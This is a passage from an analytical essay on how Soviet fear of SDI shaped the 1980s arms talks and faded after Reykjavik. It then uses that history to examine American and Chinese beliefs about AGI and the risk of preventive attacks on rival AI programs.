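Each government still cites the other's weapons. Baptista (2026) reports in *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* that in September 2026 China urged the United States to halt its military buildup in space after Washington acknowledged having weapons in orbit. The next month the US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China could deploy beam weapons in space by the late 2020s. In *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*, written for a Chinese state newspaper, Deng (2026)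 quotes a military expert who accuses Washington of exaggerating the threat to justify its own program. Both sides have an interest in these claims, and the Pentagon's mistaken forecasts about the lasers at Sary Shagan are a reason to be cautious about new forecasts.

In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) argues that widening gaps in perception now shape the nuclear relationship between the two countries more than deliberate strategy does. It would help to know when China approved its space interceptor and what reasons its designers gave. Historians could answer those questions about Skif and Naryad-V only after the Soviet Union dissolved and Kataev's papers reached an American archive.

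## How SDI affected arms negotiations and why Soviet fear declined

While Soviet ministries sought money for anti-SDI projects, Soviet diplomats tried to limit SDI by treaty. In October 1986 Gorbachev turned down deep cuts in nuclear weapons because the deal would have let the United States test parts of SDI in space. Fourteen months later he signed a missile treaty that put no limits on SDI. Congress had increased SDI's funding in the meantime, and Soviet scientists had doubted the technology since 1983, so neither a shrinking American program nor new scientific doubts can easily explain why he changed his position.

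### The return to talks and the Geneva summit

In 1984 Moscow wanted to negotiate a ban on space weapons before discussing cuts in offensive missiles. When it proposed such talks that summer, Washington agreed to come but said it would raise offensive weapons too, and Moscow refused. In October, Soviet officials at a General Staff meeting discussed how to keep the two subjects linked. If the governments agreed on offensive cuts first, they could delay carrying them out until they had settled the question of space weapons. In November the two sides compromised on three parallel sets of talks, on space weapons, strategic weapons and intermediate-range missiles.

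Some accounts credit SDI with bringing the Soviets back to arms negotiations. Podvig thinks it probably made their return harder, because Moscow demanded limits on missile defense out of a general belief that arms cuts were impossible without them, not out of specific worries about SDI. This distinction is a fine one, since without SDI there would have been little American missile defense to limit.

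Gorbachev inherited a government divided over arms negotiations in March 1985. According to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, one group wanted to concentrate on strategic and medium-range missiles, where agreement looked most likely, while the General Staff and its allies in the Foreign Ministry gave priority to stopping an arms race in space. Gorbachev did not take a side at first.

Gorbachev met Reagan for the first time in Geneva that November. They did not settle their dispute over SDI, but Gorbachev came away convinced that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, describe how Akhromeyev and Chervov of the General Staff had by that summer secretly drafted a program for eliminating nuclear weapons, then waited for a good moment to present it. Gorbachev announced it in January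 1986. The first stage would halve strategic weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

The plan also served Soviet military interests, since a Europe without nuclear weapons would have left the Soviet Union with the larger conventional forces. Chernyaev later dismissed the plan as mostly propaganda, but it impressed him at the time. He wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed determined to end the arms race and saw no risk in doing so, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally." Someone who believed this had little reason to fear an American shield, even one that worked well. Two months later Gorbachev told his advisers to overcome their obsession with SDI.

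### What each side offered at Reykjavik

Gorbachev proposed the Reykjavik meeting and told his staff to prepare a position with "breakthrough potential." The Americans expected much less. In its briefing book, the State Department hoped at best for a ceiling on missile warheads between the American proposal of 5,500 and the Soviet proposal of 6,400 (Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Reykjavik File*, 2006).

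The Soviet preparatory papers expressed more alarm about SDI than the scientists' reports did. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, quotes warnings that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defenses, and that limits on American testing would "gain the time to conduct analogous work in our own country." Yonas knew how little the program had achieved, so he considers these briefings wildly exaggerated. Some of them were, but one predicted full-scale development of X-ray lasers and similar weapons in the second half of the 1990s, close to the Velikhov commission's date of about 2000 for prototypes.

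By the last session, on 12 October, the two drafts had a lot in common. Both appear in the American record, the State Department's *Cold War* (1986).

| | American draft | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Neither side withdraws for ten years | Same |
| Testing | Whatever the treaty permits | No tests of space components in space; laboratory work allowed |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Same |
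| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate strategic offensive arms |
| After 1996 | Either side may deploy defenses unless they agree otherwise | Negotiate what to do next |

The American draft would have left each side its bombers and cruise missiles. That favored the United States, because the Soviet Union kept a much larger share of its strategic warheads on missiles in silos. When Gorbachev objected, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." The leaders also nearly agreed on medium-range missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Gorbachev told reporters each side would have kept only 100 during the first five years, with none in Europe, and Moscow would have stopped insisting on counting British and French missiles.

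### What "laboratory" meant

The remaining dispute was over where the United States could test SDI. Under the traditional interpretation, the ABM Treaty banned testing space-based defenses, but the Reagan administration had adopted a broader interpretation that would permit some tests. A promise to do only what the treaty allowed therefore did not settle the dispute. Gorbachev wanted the word "laboratory" in the text to rule out the broader interpretation.

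He never defined the word precisely. His draft banned only tests of space components in space, but in conversation he also objected to testing in the atmosphere. He would allow mockups and prototypes as long as they stayed in the laboratory. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the Soviets wanted to make the treaty stricter than its terms. The complaint was reasonable if the limit covered ground-based interceptors, which the treaty allowed both sides to test at fixed sites, but it was weaker for weapons in orbit.

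Gorbachev had explained in Time's *An Interview with Mikhail Gorbachev* why he wanted to stop the program so early. He argued that nobody would pay for the next stage if research could not lead to weapons, but that a government would not stop once it had spent billions, a problem he also had with his own defense industry.

Yonas thinks SDI would have lost little under a ban on space tests. He saw "plenty of wiggle room" in the definition of a laboratory and enough unsolved problems to occupy researchers for years. The American Physical Society's long timetable for beam weapons supports his view. Interceptors were closer to being ready, so the ban would have delayed them more.

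### Why the deal failed

Reagan said that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that conservative critics were already attacking him. He said a defense would protect against a madman who built missiles again, much like keeping a gas mask after a ban on poison gas. His advisers had also told him the limit was a trap. Rowny, a US arms negotiator at the summit, recalls that during a break they convinced Reagan that Gorbachev was "simply trying to kill" SDI.

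Reagan also asked why anyone would object to a defense against missiles that no longer existed. The best answer concerns the years before and after the missiles reached zero. Cuts make the same shield more valuable: the one in the earlier example, which can destroy 800 warheads, stops 8 percent of a force of 10,000 but 16 percent of a force of 5,000. Both drafts barred deployment during the reductions, but if the United States spent that decade testing in space, it could deploy soon afterwards. If either country then rebuilt its missiles, only the United States would have a shield.

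In the Soviet record (the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*), Gorbachev said that if he accepted this, people in Moscow would "call me a fool and irresponsible leader." When Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favor, Gorbachev replied that he could understand a request to buy more American grain, but not this.

The Politburo had approved Gorbachev's negotiating points in a resolution, and a Hoover Press commentary on the Soviet papers concludes that he probably could not go beyond them.

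The two governments also distrusted each other. Reagan accused the Soviets of already violating the ABM Treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. He offered to share SDI technology, but Gorbachev dismissed the offer, saying the United States would not even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet delegation, told Nitze that the American proposal required "an exceptional level of trust."

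Yonas suggests instead that Gorbachev was trying to restrain his own defense industry. The Skif-DM spacecraft was nearly complete, and a ban on space tests would have given him a reason to stop the program behind it. Podvig's finding that Soviet leaders doubted they could control the industry makes this plausible. But Yonas offers no record of Gorbachev mentioning Skif-DM in connection with the talks. Gorbachev also let the launch go ahead seven months later, which he probably would not have done if stopping it had been his main purpose.

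Even if the leaders had agreed on the word "laboratory," total nuclear disarmament would probably not have followed. The American military soon warned that eliminating just ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional spending, and Reagan's written instructions after the summit left out his statements about abolishing all nuclear weapons. The laboratory dispute did more damage to efforts to reach an agreement on medium-range missiles and a 50 percent cut in strategic arms, because these had much better prospects.

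### Moscow reconsiders

According to Chernyaev's notes, Gorbachev said on the flight home that he was now even more of an optimist and understood that Reagan was not completely free to decide. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had "a caveman outlook," but that the summit had been a breakthrough.

The Soviet position on testing began to soften almost immediately. On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, though still not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered this a serious concession. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. This overstates the change, because the dispute had centered on tests in space. Around this time, the CIA noticed Soviet officials claiming that the Americans had misunderstood their position on testing.

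The Americans did not accept the offer. At a meeting in Vienna in November, Shultz refused to discuss what the treaty allowed. Reagan's government was soon in crisis over the Iran-Contra affair, which involved secret arms sales to Iran. On 1 December Gorbachev complained that Washington was doing nothing in the spirit of Reykjavik, and mentioned that his generals were "hissing among themselves" about his disarmament proposals.

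Gorbachev had tied every agreement to SDI, a position both governments called the "package." American visitors, including Henry Kissinger, discussed it with Akhromeyev in early 1987. They told him that further progress required negotiating the issues separately, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

### Sakharov's argument

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, made the same case that February at an international disarmament forum in Moscow. Gorbachev had released him from internal exile two months earlier. Time magazine published his speeches. *Of Arms and Reforms* contains the clearest Soviet argument for dropping the linkage.

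Sakharov called SDI a "Maginot line in space," after the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. He expected antisatellite weapons, decoys and faster-burning missiles to defeat it. He disputed the argument that even a poor defense could stop a weakened retaliation, because the retaliation might not be so weak and nearly every method of defeating the shield would also work for a retaliatory strike. He also doubted that space stations would be good platforms for attacking the ground, because they were vulnerable and their missiles would carry much lighter warheads than ground-based missiles of the same cost.

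The harder problem was that the United States might deploy a defense after Moscow cut its missiles. If Moscow kept the package, Sakharov thought, there would be no cuts, the arms race would continue and American deployment would be inevitable. If Moscow dropped it, SDI would probably lose support in the United States. If Washington deployed anyway, the Soviet Union could stop its reductions, build mobile missiles and attack the satellites, for about what continuing the arms race would cost. Dropping the package would therefore probably leave Moscow better off, and about as well off even if Washington deployed.

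This reasoning holds even if SDI was not certain to fail. Sakharov conceded that research might produce unexpected successes, and he did not expect either side to stop it. But the Soviet Union had to be able to respond in time. Designing new missiles takes many years, though so does building a space defense, and the Americans could not have hidden the launches it required.

Velikhov and Kokoshin argued against Sakharov at the forum. They had spent four years explaining why SDI would not work, yet they still defended a policy of refusing arms cuts until the United States limited it. They may have been defending the government's line rather than their own views. Still, the exchange shows that a person could dismiss the technology and support linking it to arms cuts. Sakharov opposed the linkage even though he allowed for technical surprises.

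### Untying the package

The Politburo decided on 26 February 1987 to separate medium-range missiles from the other issues. In his book *Perestroika* (1987), Gorbachev wrote that he had discussed the forum with his Politburo colleagues before this "major new compromise." Frank von Hippel, in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (2017), gives Sakharov much of the credit. Von Hippel helped organize the forum and presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev at the Kremlin, so he knew the events well but was not a neutral observer. He also reports the influence of a memo that Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, sent Gorbachev the day before the Politburo met. Yakovlev urged the same step, mainly on the basis of European and American public opinion.

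The Politburo also did less than Sakharov had recommended. He wanted to separate all missile cuts from SDI, including cuts to intercontinental missiles, but the Politburo at first separated only the cuts to medium-range missiles. This was a much easier decision because SDI was mainly meant to stop missiles aimed at the United States, which the Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe could not reach. A treaty would also remove the American Pershing II, which Gorbachev described as "a gun pressed to our temple." So even a Soviet leader who was still terrified of SDI could have accepted this trade.

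Rowny recalls that in the fall of 1987 Soviet negotiators again tried to trade progress on the treaty for limits on SDI. Meanwhile, they made other concessions, agreeing to eliminate their newly deployed SS-23 missile, the History News Network reports.

Shortly before the Washington summit that December, Gorbachev told an American television interviewer that SDI research within the ABM Treaty was "not a subject for negotiations." The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Researching Space Defenses, Gorbachev Says* also quotes him acknowledging in the interview that the Soviet Union was doing basic research of its own, which Velikhov had denied two years earlier. In Washington, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated about 2,700 missiles, and agreed in principle to halve their strategic warheads. Negotiators continued to discuss missile defense, but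 Podvig judges that the Soviet side had effectively dropped the issue. This is better evidence of reduced fear than the INF Treaty, because SDI threatened Soviet strategic missiles, which the treaty did not cover.

### Why the fear declined

The earlier hedging calculation helps separate the possible causes. The danger from SDI depended on three things multiplied together:

danger = probability that it works × probability that the United States exploits it × damage left after countermeasures

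Reducing any one of these factors to a tenth reduces the danger to a tenth. Soviet behavior alone therefore cannot show which one changed, but the timing gives some clues.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Better technical estimates | By 1987 Soviet experts knew SDI's plans in more detail | The main skeptical conclusions dated from 1983 |
| Confidence in countermeasures | Detailed plans existed by 1987 | Leaders approved the programs about six months after untying the package |
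| Limits set by Congress | Congress resisted tests in space | SDI's funding was still rising |
| Economic priorities | Gorbachev wanted to reduce the arms burden | He had wanted this since 1985 |
| Trust | Repeated meetings with Reagan | Gorbachev was angry with Washington in December 1986 |

Confidence in countermeasures probably best explains the change on strategic weapons. Gorbachev said that a tenth of the American investment would be enough to frustrate SDI, an idea von Hippel attributes to Velikhov's group. The timing is also less of a problem than it looks, because Soviet officials compared four possible futures for their missile forces in January 1987, a month before the Politburo's decision. In one of them, both countries halved their offensive weapons and the United States then withdrew from its treaties. The package had been meant to prevent that danger, but Soviet planners were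 now treating it as something they could prepare for.

Congress helped more by opposing tests in space than by limiting the budget. Democrats took control of the Senate in January 1987, and Sam Nunn, who chaired its Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan that Congress would cut SDI deeply if he adopted the broad interpretation of the treaty. By December the administration had agreed to observe the narrower interpretation for the time being. This gave Gorbachev part of what he had demanded at Reykjavik without his making a concession in return.

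Economic concerns explain why Gorbachev wanted arms agreements better than they explain why he stopped worrying about SDI, since a government desperate to save money can still be afraid. Before Reykjavik he warned that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already "at the limit of our possibilities." Chernyaev made a similar point in notes for Gorbachev, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Excerpts from Chernyaev's Theses Prepared for Gorbachev's Report to the Defense Council*.

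Savranskaya and Blanton emphasize learning and trust. Gorbachev probably did become less worried that the United States would attack, and Chernyaev's diary suggests that this began before Reykjavik. There is less evidence of growing trust in the winter of 1986–87, when he thought the Americans were retreating from what they had said at the summit. Some of the warmest gestures came later. In the spring of 1988, Reagan told reporters in Moscow that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another era." Gorbachev had privately requested this retraction, according to *Geneva to Moscow*.

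The most useful missing evidence would be a full record of the reasons Politburo members gave on 26 February 1987 and the briefings on SDI that Gorbachev received after Reykjavik. A new estimate that put American deployment later would support the technical explanation. If the estimates stayed the same but the generals expressed more confidence in their missiles, countermeasures would be the likelier cause. Repeated references to Nunn or American public opinion would suggest a political cause. Some of these papers may be in the General Staff's archives, which historians have had no access to.

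### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Yonas quotes, wrote in 1992 that SDI may have been especially effective in "promoting internal reform in the Soviet Union" and may have pushed its leaders "over the edge." The best version of this argument requires only that Gorbachev expected an expensive new competition that he would lose, and he said something very like that before Reykjavik. It does not depend on SDI working or on the Soviet Union going bankrupt copying it.

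The summit is also evidence for SDI's influence. Gorbachev offered large concessions if Reagan would limit SDI, including a 50 percent cut that covered the SS-18s, the missiles that most worried Washington. Reagan refused, and a year later the Soviets were offering most of the same concessions without the condition. On this view, Reagan gained more by keeping SDI than he would have by trading it away.

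Podvig instead thinks Gorbachev wanted the cuts for their own sake and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. Gorbachev's concessions after Reykjavik support this reading. If he had offered the cuts only in exchange for limits on SDI, he would presumably have withdrawn them when he failed to get the limits, but he offered more. Long before SDI, Soviet military planners had also begun to doubt that they could win a nuclear war, after General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 showed that their armies could not advance across a radioactive Europe.

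Podvig also argues that SDI strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from confrontation, while negotiations gave their opponents an alternative to offer. Most Soviet space weapons projects lapsed as agreement came closer, which is consistent with this argument.

Podvig's case that SDI obstructed agreement is strongest for the months between Reykjavik and February 1987, when the package linking a missile treaty to SDI held up the treaty, although its main terms were already close. His case is weaker for the rest of that year, because SDI was only one of many disputes, and Rowny counted 36 unresolved issues in late October. As Sakharov pointed out, the linkage was Moscow's choice, so the Soviet government shares responsibility for the delay. Podvig's evidence also comes mainly from defense-industry papers, which are a poor guide to why Gorbachev wanted to reform the country. SDI could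 have made Gorbachev more eager for an agreement while also making one harder to reach.

Most participants had reputations to protect, so their later judgments are not much help. In interviews in 1993, Velikhov called the idea that SDI brought down the Soviet Union "a kind of a historic injustice," and Sagdeev called it "nonsense." Gorbachev credited his own reforms. Yonas's view is more interesting because he had helped plan SDI and had a stake in its success. He long believed that it played some part in ending the Cold War, but after studying the Reykjavik records he concluded that it had mainly been an obstacle to an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons.

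## What the United States and China believe about advanced AI

Soviet alarm over SDI depended on more than whether the weapons would work, and the same is true of American and Chinese alarm over advanced AI. A government can expect its rival to build a very capable AI system but doubt that the system would win a war or that the rival would stay ahead for long.

Most of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at or above human level, though definitions vary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor chose their own definition. Karl Mueller of RAND requires that the AI also be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own. James Fearon, a political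 scientist at Stanford, uses the term for everything from current AI to "superintelligence" that vastly exceeds human ability. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) requires only that AGI match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks.

### Four beliefs behind a threat estimate

A government that worries about a rival's AGI usually believes that AGI can be built, that it will arrive by some date, that it will give its owner a decisive military or economic advantage, and that the owner's lead will last.

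Experts who accept that AGI is possible disagree about when it will arrive. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, forecast in the 2025 collection that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought economies and armed forces would need more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. The forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because Brundage counted only work done on computers and Mueller's definition of AGI is more demanding.

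The usual argument for a decisive and lasting lead is that AI could speed up its own development. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains how a small lead might grow. The first group to automate AI research gets better AI, which speeds up its research and leads to still better AI. Once far enough ahead, that group could interfere with its rivals' projects and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

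Fearon doubts that the last step follows. Building even a brilliantly designed weapon still requires factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. He also doubts that economic growth gives a country much power over a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, a country could win the race to AGI, become much richer, and still be unable to conquer or easily coerce its main rival.

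Multiplying the beliefs together shows how two analysts can mostly agree about the technology but disagree about the threat. The figures are only illustrative.

| Probability that | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| A rival builds AGI first, by 2035 | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| AGI then gives a decisive advantage | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| The lead then lasts | 25 percent | 75 percent |
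| All three happen | 4.5 percent | 30 percent |

Analyst A is more confident that AGI is coming but much less alarmed. If a series of impressive new models convinces both that the rival will certainly build AGI first, A's estimate of the threat rises to 5 percent and B's to 60 percent. The same news can therefore leave one official calm and frighten another, even if both interpret it correctly. The calculation also leaves out whether the rival would use its advantage to attack, which was an important part of the Soviet estimate of SDI.

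### Mueller's argument about perception

Mueller argues that competition over AI can cause a war only if it gives leaders a new motive for using force and they then decide that an attack is worth the losses and risks. Both steps depend on what the leaders expect. He concludes that the actual rate of progress toward AGI, and even its actual consequences, matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about them.

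Mueller expects that leaders could overestimate or underestimate how close a rival is to an overwhelming advantage, because outsiders will probably find progress toward AGI hard to anticipate or monitor precisely. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is months away might order an attack, while one who does not notice that a rival really is that close will not.

The Soviet experience partly supports Mueller's argument, since Soviet leaders worried about a defense that their own scientists doubted. But an American analyst who knew exactly what the Politburo believed about lasers would still have predicted Soviet weapons programs badly, because many of them began before SDI and survived through lobbying. The argument applies better to a decision that a few leaders make quickly, such as whether to bomb a data center, than to a research program that ministries and companies shape over many years.

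Beliefs also change in response to events, and probably faster for AI than they did for SDI, because a president can use an AI system every day but could not try out an orbiting laser.

### A shield against nuclear attack

Mueller lists four capabilities that AGI's advocates have said it could give a state: offensive military and cyber power that other states could not stop, explosive economic growth, tools for manipulating a rival's political system, and a defense that makes the state invulnerable, particularly to a large nuclear strike. Such a defense is very close to what Reagan proposed in 1983, but AI is now the reason to think it might work.

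Fearon asks what would follow if AGI quickly solved missile defense and produced Reagan's Star Wars shield. He thinks the obstacles are even worse than those facing a perfect first strike. One is that nobody can test such a system at full scale, even though hardware, software or people could fail at thousands of points. Parnas made a similar objection to SDI's software in 1985. AGI could improve the simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions about events that have never happened. Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether the new predictions were better or just misleading. Even a program that an AI had proved correct would depend on its designers' assumptions about enemy decoys.

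The enemy would also adapt. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit can change course unpredictably. A general can choose an attack route by flipping a coin in private, and no computer can predict the result without information about the flip. Decoys add to the problem. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to track every nuclear weapon may be impossible for any computer that could be built.

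Finally, a state that could not get its missiles through could deliver its bombs another way. It might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers do with drugs, or release underwater drones near that country's ports. Russia's Poseidon torpedo suggests that governments respond this way. Fearon allows that an AGI might detect all these attempts, but says only that this "would really be something."

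Fearon's case against a perfect shield is strong, and most of it would have been familiar to Carter or Sakharov. It is weaker against the fear Soviet writers expressed most often, that a leaky shield could stop the few warheads left after a first strike. Fearon accepts that AGI might make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed. He expects the threatened country to respond by making its weapons harder to find, and warns that this competition could itself be costly and dangerous. He thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely even then, because no leader could be confident that so many untested steps would all work.

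Fearon also makes an exception for AI that can control people's minds, which would defeat almost any precaution. He considers such AI fanciful, but the fourth capability on Mueller's list is a milder version of it. A government that took this possibility seriously would find much of Fearon's reassurance irrelevant.

### When a state might attack first

If leaders came to believe in a decisive and lasting lead, they might launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. Mueller's examples include missile strikes on data centers and chip factories, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods against countries developing nuclear weapons.

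Burdette and Demelash identified four variables that affect this decision: the kind of shift in power that a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. In *Import AI 430* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes them from a later version of the study. The variables help explain why Moscow responded to SDI by building countermeasures and never seriously threatened American laboratories.

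| Variable | Moscow and SDI | A rival's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Slow, with beam weapons unlikely before about 2000 | Possibly sudden, if AI speeds up its own development |
| Effectiveness of an early attack | Low, since the work was spread over many laboratories and satellites would be easier targets later | Uncertain, since copies of a model may survive the loss of a data center |
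| Cost of an early attack | A high risk of nuclear war | Similar for missile strikes, perhaps much lower for covert sabotage |
| Belief that conflict is inevitable | Weakening under Gorbachev | Likely to differ among leaders |

The differences in the first and third rows are the most worrying. Soviet planners had more than a decade to respond and could see that an attack on the United States would be suicidal. A government that feared a sudden loss of power, and thought it could cripple a rival's project without being identified, would have less reason to wait.

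Burdette and Demelash argue that the most dangerous combination of beliefs is that AGI will bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger increases if leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. In Analyst A and B's table, this combination corresponds to high values in the lower rows and an early date. Believing only that AGI is feasible would not be enough to create this danger.

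The study considered three scenarios and found the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also found that a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of the revised study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives the same conclusions. A plausible explanation is that a country with AGI already knows whether it works and may be able to use it to attack more effectively or with fewer resources, while its weaker rival would have to attack based on a forecast.

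Clark concludes from the study that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, explaining the technology to them could make war more likely. He still thinks most people would consider it crazy not to inform them. Telling officials that AI is advancing quickly is different from telling them that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, and the evidence for the first claim is much better, which makes the dilemma less severe.

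Simulations provide some evidence about how people act on these beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through a crisis on the way to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. In a separate role-playing game, teams acted as governments and technology companies competing over AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI."

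The game suggests that the danger is an attack by the country that is behind, while Burdette and Demelash consider the country with a monopoly the greater risk. Neither result can settle the matter, because players do not face the consequences of a real war, and building a game around a race to AGI leads them to take that race seriously. The RAND result is better evidence that the third and fourth beliefs influence decisions than of how often real governments would attack.

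### American leaders and their advisers

President Trump has repeatedly described AI as a contest that the United States must win. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, he wrote that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power" (GovCIO Media, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). He declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, CIO Dive reported. That November he ordered the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research, and the order described the country as being in a decisive technological race (TRT World, *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*). By September 2026 his view had become "whoever wins AI wins" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

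These statements are good evidence that Trump considers AI important to national power, but weaker evidence of his views on AGI, because a country could want to lead in AI for the sake of exports, better weapons or scientific discoveries. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) divides the national competition into five races, only one of which is the race to AGI. A president who promises to win "the AI race" could mean any of them.

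The US government's new vocabulary makes its beliefs about AI harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), which became the federal government's preferred term in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). An American official who writes about "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, and a foreign analyst who counted such references would overestimate Washington's belief in AGI.

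Trump's instructions to the national security agencies are more practical. In June 2026 he directed them to adopt AI faster, adapt the best commercial systems, and make sure the systems they deployed were reliable and controllable, according to a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). The directive shows confidence that AI is already useful to soldiers and intelligence officers, but one could support it without expecting a decisive weapon.

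Before the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. His emphasis differs from Trump's but does not contradict it, since an official can want both to win the race and to avoid an accident along the way.

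The clearest American statements about whether AGI could be decisive come from outside the executive branch. According to The Washington Times (2025), RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon." He presented this only as a possibility for senators to prepare for. Fearon replied in the collection published that September that this danger was not likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks.

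RAND researchers recommend different attitudes toward advanced AI, so no single paper of theirs should be read as the view of RAND, let alone of Washington. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, admit that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, but want officials to prepare for severe disruption whether or not they expect it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of a lasting first-mover advantage drives the race, and that the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI.

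American AI companies have been more explicit than the government about what they are trying to build. The major laboratories have all named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, according to Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They also benefit when investors and officials expect them to succeed. They somewhat resemble the Soviet missile-building ministry, which had its own reasons to take American lasers seriously, though outsiders can test the companies' products.

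### Chinese officials, companies and scholars

Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan makes AI central to a drive to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The phrase resembles American language about winning and is equally vague about AGI. Chinese leaders could pursue that goal by spreading ordinary AI through factories and government offices.

For several years, Beijing has also described AI as a danger. In a 2021 position paper, Chinese officials warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Trump in September 2026, the Chinese government extended this principle to all AI, stating that it "must be kept under human control."

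Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders judge the risks of AI partly by whether it threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. A government afraid of losing control of AI at home has a reason to limit it that is unrelated to the United States. China's calls for human control might reflect this fear, concern about nuclear war, a wish to look responsible, or all three.

The two governments described the September meeting differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government said more cautiously that the countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together against its misuse. It is unclear from either text whether the leaders expect AGI soon. Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would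 not restrain either side's development, so a government with almost any view of AGI could agree to them while giving up little.

Opinions about Chinese companies also conflict. Chorev and Predd write that leading firms in both countries are racing to achieve AGI. Arnold sees a difference, because Chinese laboratories usually present their ambitions as part of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. But firms with close ties to the government have reason to repeat its language, so their statements may be weak evidence of what they are trying to build.

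Some Chinese scholarship takes a more cooperative view. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, acknowledges that no major power wants to fall behind but argues that no country can manage the worst risks alone. It names cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and disinformation as areas where instability could spread across borders. Such essays show what Chinese experts can say in public but, like Velikhov's articles on SDI, do not establish what the leadership believes.

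Mueller suggests two reasons why Beijing might have little interest in a preventive attack even if it expected the Americans to reach AGI first. Chinese leaders might plan to copy American advances quickly and use them more effectively, so they would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company. Mueller does not claim to know what Chinese leaders think. Either reason would weaken the fourth belief, that the leader's advantage will last, even if Chinese leaders had no doubts about the technology.

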